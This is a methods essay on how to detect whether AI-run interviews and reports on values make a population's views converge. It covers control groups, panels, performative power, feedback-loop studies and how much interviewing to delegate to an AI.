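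### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Values can also converge for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war or a recession. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing the effects of such causes. It compares the change in the spread of ratings of a value, such as independence, among people exposed to the research with the change among people who weren't.

| | Before | After | Change |
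|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the AI's interviews and reports | 1.20 | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| Not exposed | 1.18 | 1.15 | −0.03 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.09 |

Spread fell in both groups, so the team attributes only 0.09 of the fall to exposure. The team can run the same calculation on the average, or on the gap between two groups, to find out which changes in the first table occurred.

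The method assumes that, without exposure, the exposed group's spread would also have fallen by 0.03, to 1.17. Randomly choosing who is exposed makes this plausible. Otherwise, the team needs several earlier rounds that show the two groups changing in parallel. The assumption is weakest when the groups start far apart. Suppose the unexposed group's spread had fallen from 0.60 to 0.57, a loss of 5%. If the team expected the same percentage fall in the exposed group, it would subtract 0.06 (5% of 1.20) and attribute the remaining 0.06 to exposure, but if it expected the same fall in points, it would subtract only 0.03 and attribute 0.09 to exposure.

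Small samples make such estimates very uncertain. If each group had 1,000 new respondents in each round and ratings followed a bell curve, the margin of error would be about 0.10, so the fall of 0.09 could be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size would require about 2,600 people per group in each round. Surveying the same people in both rounds would reduce this to about 1,300 per group, if their ratings in the two rounds correlated at .7.

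### When the findings reach the comparison group

The calculation gives the effect of exposure only if the comparison group remains unexposed. In general:

estimate = effect on the exposed group − effect on the comparison group

Suppose nothing else was changing people's values, and the comparison group's spread fell by 0.03 only because some members had read about the study in the news. The true effect on the exposed group would be 0.12, and the team would understate it by a quarter. If the findings influenced both groups equally, the estimate would be zero, however much the whole population had converged.

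Leaks can also make the effect look too large. Suppose a recession would have reduced the spread by 0.05 in both groups, but some people in the comparison group heard the findings and reacted against them, which raised that group's spread by 0.02. The team would again see a fall of 0.03 in the comparison group and attribute 0.09 to exposure, when the true effect was 0.07.

The team can check whether findings have reached the comparison group by asking its members which of several findings they have heard, including some false ones to catch guessing. It shouldn't simply drop those who recognise the real ones, because people who follow the news may differ in their values. As in a test of publication, randomising whole towns and measuring values before any press release make such leaks less likely. But if a company builds the findings into an assistant that people everywhere use, every town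 is exposed. To keep a comparison group, the company would have to withhold the new version from some randomly chosen places.

The drawback of randomising towns is that a study needs many of them. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, which ranked unfamiliar songs by earlier downloads and let people choose what to hear. Because early favourites attracted more listeners, a song's popularity varied widely across otherwise identical settings. If people in a town influence each other in this way, two towns that receive the same report could settle on different values. Values would then vary less within each town and more between towns. A study of ten thousand people in two towns would therefore give very little evidence about the typical effect of a report, much less than a study of a hundred people in each of a hundred towns.

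### Panels, staggered rollouts and long-running surveys

The simplest comparison group is an AI-free panel. The team draws a random sample, gives it the same questionnaire every few months, and never interviews it with an AI or sends it the findings. Panel members will still use chatbots at work, so the panel is free of AI only within the research. Recruiting only people who avoid AI would reduce that outside exposure, but they might already differ from other people in how much they value tradition or independence.

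A panel can also change because of its own questionnaire, or because people with unusual values get bored and leave, which reduces the spread of answers. The team should therefore add a random sample of first-time respondents in each round. If their answers vary more than those of long-standing members, the panel itself has probably caused some of the apparent convergence.

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the interviews or reports, but in random order. For example, a team could start with ten of 40 towns and add ten more every six months. If spread falls in each set of towns soon after its own start date, a recession is an unlikely explanation, because it would have hit all the towns at once. The team should compare each new set with towns that haven't started, not with those that started earlier, whose values may still be changing in response. Once the last ten towns start,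 after 18 months, no comparison group is left, so a rollout at this speed could miss slow convergence.

Long-running surveys recorded people's values before AI interviews existed. Daryani and colleagues used four rounds of the World Values Survey, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023, to map each country on two dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. They cite Jackson and Medvedev (2024), who found that surveyed values had diverged across countries over the past four decades. Convergence now would reverse that trend and be a good reason to look for a cause, though AI would be only one candidate.

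These surveys are too slow and too coarse to serve as the only monitor. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, 26 had only three measurements in more than twenty years. To classify each country's path, they divided the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it travelled. A country that moved 0.3 units in one direction and then 0.2 back would score 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, while one that never turned would score 1. Comparing only the first and last surveys would miss most of the first country's movement.

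After accounting for sampling error, they classified ten countries as moving in one direction, four as stable and seven as possible reversals. The other 19 were ambiguous. National surveys that leave so many countries' trends unclear over two decades are unlikely to detect the effect of an interview study within a year or two. Monitoring also requires identical questions in every round, which is hard to achieve. The researchers had to leave out at least one component for nine countries because too many answers were missing in some round, and they note that the gaps were concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions.

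Replacing the missing rounds with AI predictions would be a mistake. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested captured only part of the change recorded in surveys, predicted change where little had occurred, and rarely reproduced reversals. A series that mixed real and simulated rounds could show trends caused entirely by the switch between them.

### How far a company could move people

Monitoring reveals what has already happened. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm could move a population if it chose to. Let U be the set of people, z(u) the data on person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data on that person if the firm took action f. Performative power is:

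P = max over f of [average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]]

E is the expected value, and dist is any distance measure that suits the question. For values, z could be a person's rating of security, and dist could be the number of points by which that rating changes. Suppose the company could publish a report, which would move people's ratings by 0.1 points on average, or build the report's findings into an assistant, which would move them by 0.4. If it has no other options, its performative power is 0.4, even if it does neither.

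Outsiders will rarely know every action a company could take. But P is the maximum effect across those actions, so the measured effect of any one of them is a lower bound on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a regulator could use the measure to judge in advance whether a platform can cause some change, or to estimate afterwards how much change it caused.

Performative power counts increases and decreases equally, whether they make people more alike or less, so it doesn't measure convergence. An experiment that compares only averages will miss changes that cancel out, which is another reason to treat its results as lower bounds.

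Hardt and colleagues also proved that a firm with little performative power does about as well by learning from the data it already has as by steering people. In their model of a market, the ability to personalise decisions increases a firm's power, while competition reduces it, because people can leave. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, that power can fall to zero. But someone who switches AI assistants escapes the first one's influence on their values only if the second doesn't push them in the same direction, and all three systems that Rahman and colleagues tested pushed the same way.

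Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search. Their case study was the European Commission's finding that Google had favoured its own shopping service over its rivals. They asked 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search before the page appeared. It might swap the first two results or hide the advertisements. The extension recorded the position of each result a person clicked, but not the search terms. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

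The first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over clicks on that result was at least that large among these users. The researchers had contacted volunteers they trusted, either personally or by email, so the sample didn't represent the public. However, the Commission's evidence contained a similar figure for a two-place drop in the UK.

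Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that treated clicks as proof of relevance would therefore have found support for almost any of these orderings. A study of values can seem to confirm its own earlier report in the same way.

The experiment is a good model for research on values because it ran while people used the system as they ordinarily would, and it didn't need the company's cooperation. The researchers also discarded each person's first four days, when awareness of the study was most likely to affect behaviour, and kept their changes small enough that users in an initial test didn't seem to notice them.

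The researchers assigned each search at random, which works if rearranging one page of results doesn't affect what people do on the next. But a conversation that makes someone care more about security might affect every later conversation, so a study of values would have to randomly assign people instead of searches, keep them in the same group for months, and recruit far more than 85 of them.

### The closest evidence

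A limited search found no study showing that AI-run research on values has made a population's values converge. It also found no study from 2026 that tracked people's values over time and compared people such research had reached with people it hadn't. Anthropic's follow-up on well-being surveyed the same people twice, but all of them were Claude users. The closest evidence is about judgments of faces and dots, simulated people, and the topics people raise with chatbots.

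*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. Fifty people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, rose from 50% "more sad" at baseline to 61% in the last block of trials.

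Participants hardly changed when they saw other people's answers instead of the network's. One reason is that the network had exaggerated the original tilt and people hadn't. Participants were also more willing to follow an AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when the researchers told them the same network was a person.

The network exaggerated the tilt because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When it was trained on correct labels with a 3-point tilt, its output had the same tilt, but when it was trained on random labels with that tilt, it labeled every set "more sad". People's statements about their values are often vague, so a classifier trained on them might also turn a slight majority into a large one, making the population look more uniform than it was.

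These experiments support the idea that small biases can grow as they pass between people and AI, but they do not show convergence in values. The main results measure the average answer, so they show a shared shift rather than a fall in spread. The loop also stopped after one turn, since nobody trained a second network on the newly biased answers. The tasks also had correct answers, whereas nobody can check whether a person ranks security correctly. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Asking people whether an AI has changed their values is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the change.

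In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define "lock-in" as a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They hypothesize a feedback loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, and new models then learn the reinforced beliefs, until the population settles on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if:

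(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, recycled opinion gains weight faster than new evidence can accumulate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. A large population won't necessarily cross it, because people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less than a talk with a few friends. Questions about values may have no true answer, but the same double counting could still make people more confident in whatever view was common at the start.

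Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each agent held an opinion on a controversial question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. On all four questions, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. But the agents were copies of the same model, which makes agreement easier, and they received no new evidence from outside. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but it gives little evidence of how likely lock-in is among people.

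For real-world evidence, the researchers used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity as the average distance between two randomly chosen concepts, from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

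The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, because most other causes change gradually. The trend turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. To check that this didn't only reflect a change in who was using the site, they followed the most active 1% of users. All six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither came from the main measure.

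These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The messages record what people wanted to discuss with a chatbot, which can change when a new version gets better at some task. Two people who write about religion may have opposite views of it, so less variety in topics doesn't necessarily mean less variety in values. Because every user got each update at the same time, there was no unexposed group to compare them with.

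Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments over longer periods, and that outsiders could do so with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test for convergence in values, such an experiment would also need to give both groups the same values questionnaire at the start and end.

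## Deciding how much of the research to give to an AI

Measuring an AI interviewer's influence takes control groups, panels and long follow-ups. A team could avoid much of that work by using human interviewers, but it would then interview far fewer people. It could also give an AI only part of the research, such as suggesting follow-up questions or classifying the answers.

### The case for delegation

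Jaravel and Geiecke (2025), in *What is it like to be interviewed by AI*, describe AI interviews as a bridge between qualitative research, which explores a few people's views in depth, and quantitative research, which covers thousands. AI interviews are also cheap. Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* puts the cost of using Jaravel and Geiecke's tool with an online recruitment platform at about £3 to £4 per participant, so a student or a small charity could afford a few hundred interviews.

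AI interviewers may also reach people whom other research misses. Nesta used one with parents of young children in London, and hoped to hear from about 200 parents instead of 20 to 30. Parents could type or send voice notes in their chosen language, and the software translated. Nesta has also suggested that teaching assistants and supermarket workers who can't spare an hour for a researcher could answer an AI's questions on the bus.

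Language is the most promising part of this case, since Nesta heard much more from people when its AI interviewed them in their own language than it had face to face. But the language and the interviewer changed together, so a human who spoke the respondent's language might have heard just as much. With an AI, Nesta doesn't have to hire such a person for every language, but the interviews become hard to check, because a team that can't find a Somali-speaking interviewer may not have anyone to read the Somali transcripts either.

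Supporters also worry that companies will build AI systems without asking most of the people who have to live with them. Anthropic argues that putting humanity at the centre of AI development requires asking people directly. This is a good argument for asking more people, but not necessarily for having an AI ask them. All 80,508 people in Anthropic's interviews already used Claude, and about 23,000 of them lived in North America, compared with only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic used an ordinary YouGov questionnaire to reach Americans who don't use AI. A Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times points out that many hard-to-reach people are also digitally disconnected.

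Not all respondents want an AI interviewer. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 38% of 66 people interviewed by an AI leaned towards a human interviewer, 20% towards an AI, and the rest chose the midpoint. The researchers advise caution in interpreting this result because the two ends of the scale didn't measure quite the same thing.

### An interviewer with other roles and interests

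Claude advises many of the people it interviews, so it also influences them outside the study. A team can reduce this problem by interviewing people with a system that participants don't otherwise use. Guven and colleagues ran their interviews on OpenHermes 2.5, a small model they hosted themselves. The researchers set the main questions, and the model generated only the follow-ups. Hosting the model kept the answers private and prevented any company from changing it during the study.

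But the system was less reliable than a person. On the first day it repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. A different model may also share some of Claude's leanings, as the experiment on value priorities suggested.

The developer's stake in the findings is harder to remove, though separating the interviewer's training from product goals would help. In the YouGov survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic published those figures, so a company with a stake can still report unwelcome results. But outsiders can't tell from one unwelcome result which other results the company left out or which questions it chose not to ask.

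### Researchers who don't read the answers

The Financial Times columnist worries mainly about scale. Once an AI has gathered tens of thousands of interviews, researchers will want it to analyse them too. The researchers may then receive a smooth summary without asking a question or reading an answer themselves, and lose touch with the complexity that qualitative research is meant to capture.

Supporters can reply that nobody could read that much. At ten minutes each, 80,508 transcripts would take one person about seven years of full-time work. A summary of them all may well reveal things that a close reading of 30 would miss. But this reply works only if someone checks the summary against the transcripts, and one person could read a random 500 in about two weeks. Anthropic's staff read some answers, and most often remarked on how moving it was to see Claude improve people's lives. Anthropic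 doesn't state in its main report how many whole interviews anyone read.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) shows what can go wrong when nobody reads the original conversations. Three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 ordinary conversations with Claude. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups saw only the resulting categories. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly phrased question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. It dropped one question from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

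In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), researchers ask for every user's attitude towards running, and Claude might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. A classifier that has to name each respondent's deepest value could just as easily name one that their answers don't support. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

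Two senior researchers at Nesta tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that analyses documents, on this kind of work. They concluded that it wasn't ready to replace human-led analysis for their research.

### Many studies with one outlook

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI could create two monocultures in science, similar to farms that plant a single crop for efficiency but can lose the whole field to one disease. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI, then assume these cover everything worth investigating. In a monoculture of knowers, AI tools that reflect one standpoint replace people with different standpoints, and researchers mistake the tools' standpoint for objectivity.

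Messeri and Crockett note that when social scientists moved their studies online, they relied more on asking people about themselves and less on observing behaviour. Cheap AI interviews could push research further in that direction, and what people say can differ from what they do. In Anthropic's earlier test on professionals, 65% said AI's main role was helping them with a task rather than doing it for them. In records of conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks fitted that description. The two samples contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but researchers who relied only on interviews wouldn't have noticed it.

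Research on AI interviewing already depends heavily on one family of models. Guven and colleagues list five earlier AI interviewing systems. All five used a version of GPT-4, though two of the studies also tried other companies' models.

Low prices probably make the opening questions in research more diverse, because charities and students who could never afford interviewers can now ask their own. But if a hundred charities use the same model, it may follow up on the answers in much the same way in all hundred studies. Messeri and Crockett think the risk may be low when researchers delegate something they could do themselves, such as writing routine code, and they recommend working in diverse teams. They also warn that monocultures can form even when every user is competent, because the productive method spreads.

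### Human pollsters change opinions too

Defenders of AI interviewing can point out that human interviewers also lead people toward certain answers, and that newspapers have published polls for decades. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to any influence at all. Whether it applies to a very large AI study depends on how many people the study reaches and how many separate organisations ask the questions.

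Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and an interview raises a respondent's rating of security by a lasting 0.2 points. A pollster who interviews 2,000 people would raise the national average by 0.000008 points. An AI that interviews 10 million would raise it by 0.04 points, or 5,000 times as much. The 0.04-point increase is still small, but it comes from one study and doesn't include any effect on people who read the findings.

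Suppose 20 organisations each interview 500,000 people. Ten of them raise ratings by 0.2 points and ten lower them by the same amount. The national average stays the same, although the ratings of 10 million people have changed. The two sets of results differ by 0.4 points, so readers can see that something is wrong. When a single AI does all the interviews, everyone's ratings move in the same direction, and there are no other results to compare them with.

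Human pollsters aren't fully independent either, since they can copy each other's questions and recruit from the same panels. But election pollsters find out how wrong they were when the votes are counted. Research on values has no similar check on how people rank security against independence, so it depends more on rival studies whose interviewers don't share the same leanings.

### What outsiders can check now

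Anthropic has released different amounts of material from its studies.

| Study | What Anthropic released | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with 1,250 professionals | All the transcripts | What people would have said without the interview |
| Interviews with 80,508 users | Percentages, category descriptions and a wall of quotations | Whether Claude classified the interviews correctly |
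| Outside groups' studies of Claude conversations | Categories and the share of conversations in each | Whether the categories match the conversations |

The professionals had agreed in advance to let their transcripts be released publicly. For the larger study, Anthropic told participants that it might publish responses without identifying details, but its main report doesn't mention releasing whole transcripts. A company that wants outside checks should ask participants before the interviews start for consent to share their transcripts. If some don't want their words made public, it could ask to show their transcripts only to approved researchers.

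The outside groups studied ordinary conversations, not interviews, but their contracts are a useful model. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, information that might help people misuse Claude, company secrets and research accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. However, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and found the process slow and expensive. Each study also drew a new random sample, so the groups couldn't follow the same people over time to see whether their values had changed.

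### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements for a study of 2,000 people. The costs are invented for illustration and assume £40 per interview by a person, £30 if an AI helps, and £4 if an AI conducts the interview.

| Arrangement | Errors the team can detect | Who can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | Differences between interviewers and between coders | Anyone with the transcripts, or a rival team with its own interviewers | £80,000 |
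| People interview with an AI's help | The same, plus the AI's influence if some interviewers work without it | The same people, if they also get a log of the AI's suggestions | £60,000 |
| An AI interviews 1,800 people and humans interview 200 | Any difference between AI and human interviewers | Anyone with the transcripts and the record of who was assigned to whom | £15,200 |
| An AI does everything | Breakdowns and differences between versions of the AI | Mainly the company that runs the AI, unless it shares transcripts and instructions | £8,000 |

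None of these arrangements reveals an error that every interviewer in the study shares, so the team would still need a group that fills out a plain form.

Having an AI assist human interviewers can hide a shared error, even though it looks like a safe compromise. If 40 interviewers follow the same AI's suggestions, much of the questioning comes from one source, although the study appears to have 40 separate interviewers. Comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal an error they all share. The team could instead switch off the suggestions in a random half of the interviews and compare the two halves.

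A comparison group of 200 interviews by humans is only a rough check. If 20 interviewers do ten interviews each, and answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between the AI and the human interviewers. It would almost certainly detect a difference as large as the shift in value priorities after people talked to an AI (0.37 to 0.51), but it would miss one as large as the shift on immigration (0.18) about 40% of the time.

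The comparison group adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger study, so companies that can afford the largest studies have the least excuse for leaving it out. At these prices, an AI could interview 80,000 people for £320,000. Having humans interview 1,000 of them would raise the cost by 11%, to £356,000.

Some studies should still use only human interviewers. Guven and colleagues recommend expert interviewers wherever resources permit, because experts build trust and adapt as new themes emerge. Their expertise matters most when a team is exploring an unfamiliar subject and doesn't yet know what to ask.

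### A decision procedure

Before choosing an arrangement, a team can answer four questions.

1. What are the stakes? The team should write down the decision that the findings will inform, and who would suffer if the main figure were wrong by ten percentage points.
2. How easily could someone reverse that decision? It helps if the people it affects can reverse it themselves.
3. What share of the population will the research reach? This includes people who take part, people who see the findings and people who use anything built on them.
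4. Can independent researchers check the work? They need the transcripts, the instructions, the model version and the freedom to publish.

A team can reasonably give all of the research to an AI if the stakes are low, the decision is easy to reverse and the research reaches few people. Someone should still read a random sample of the transcripts. If any of those three conditions fails, the team should add a human comparison group and a group that answers a plain form. If all three fail, independent researchers should check the study before anyone acts on it.

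If outsiders can't check a study of that last kind, the company shouldn't base the decision on it. Switching to human interviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would still choose the questions and decide what to publish. It could pay an independent institute to run the study instead.

There is no established threshold for "few people". One per cent of the population seems a reasonable working limit, since a 0.2-point effect on that many people would move the national average by only 0.002 points.

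### A small product study

Suppose a company makes a note-taking app with 40,000 users in a country of 50 million adults. To choose the app's default setting, it wants to know whether people would prefer automatic summaries or help writing their own. The stakes are low, and the decision is easy to reverse because users can change the setting in a few seconds. The app also reaches less than 0.1% of the country's adults.

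The company can let an AI interview 60 users, which would cost about £240 at the prices above. Staff could read all 60 transcripts in ten hours. After the release, the company should count how many users change the default, to see what they do as well as what they said. Outside access matters little here, since a mistake would waste only a few seconds of users' time.

### A national study to guide an AI system

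Suppose 20 million adults in the same country use an AI assistant. Its developer wants to know whether the assistant should give direct advice on personal decisions or encourage people to work things out for themselves. The developer plans to interview 50,000 adults and train the assistant to follow the majority.

None of the three conditions for full delegation is met here. The interviews would reach only 0.1% of adults, but the trained assistant would reach 40%. The stakes are high because people ask the assistant for advice about their health, money and marriages. The developer could retrain it within months, but that wouldn't undo a divorce that followed from its advice.

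An independent institute should therefore choose the questions, control the random assignment and have the right to publish. It could assign 48,000 people to an AI interviewer, 1,000 to a human interviewer and 1,000 to a form. If each form costs £2, the total is £234,000 before the institute's fee, compared with £200,000 for 50,000 AI interviews.

Suppose 62% of the people interviewed by the AI want encouragement to work things out for themselves, compared with 54% of those interviewed by humans and 51% of those who filled in the form. The form's margin of error is about 3 points, so the institute can't conclude that most people want this when nobody asks them follow-up questions. The AI interviews alone would suggest a clear majority.

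The developer should then let users choose how the assistant gives advice. This would make sense even if the 62% figure were accurate, because if the assistant's users resembled the public, 7.6 million of them would still prefer direct advice.
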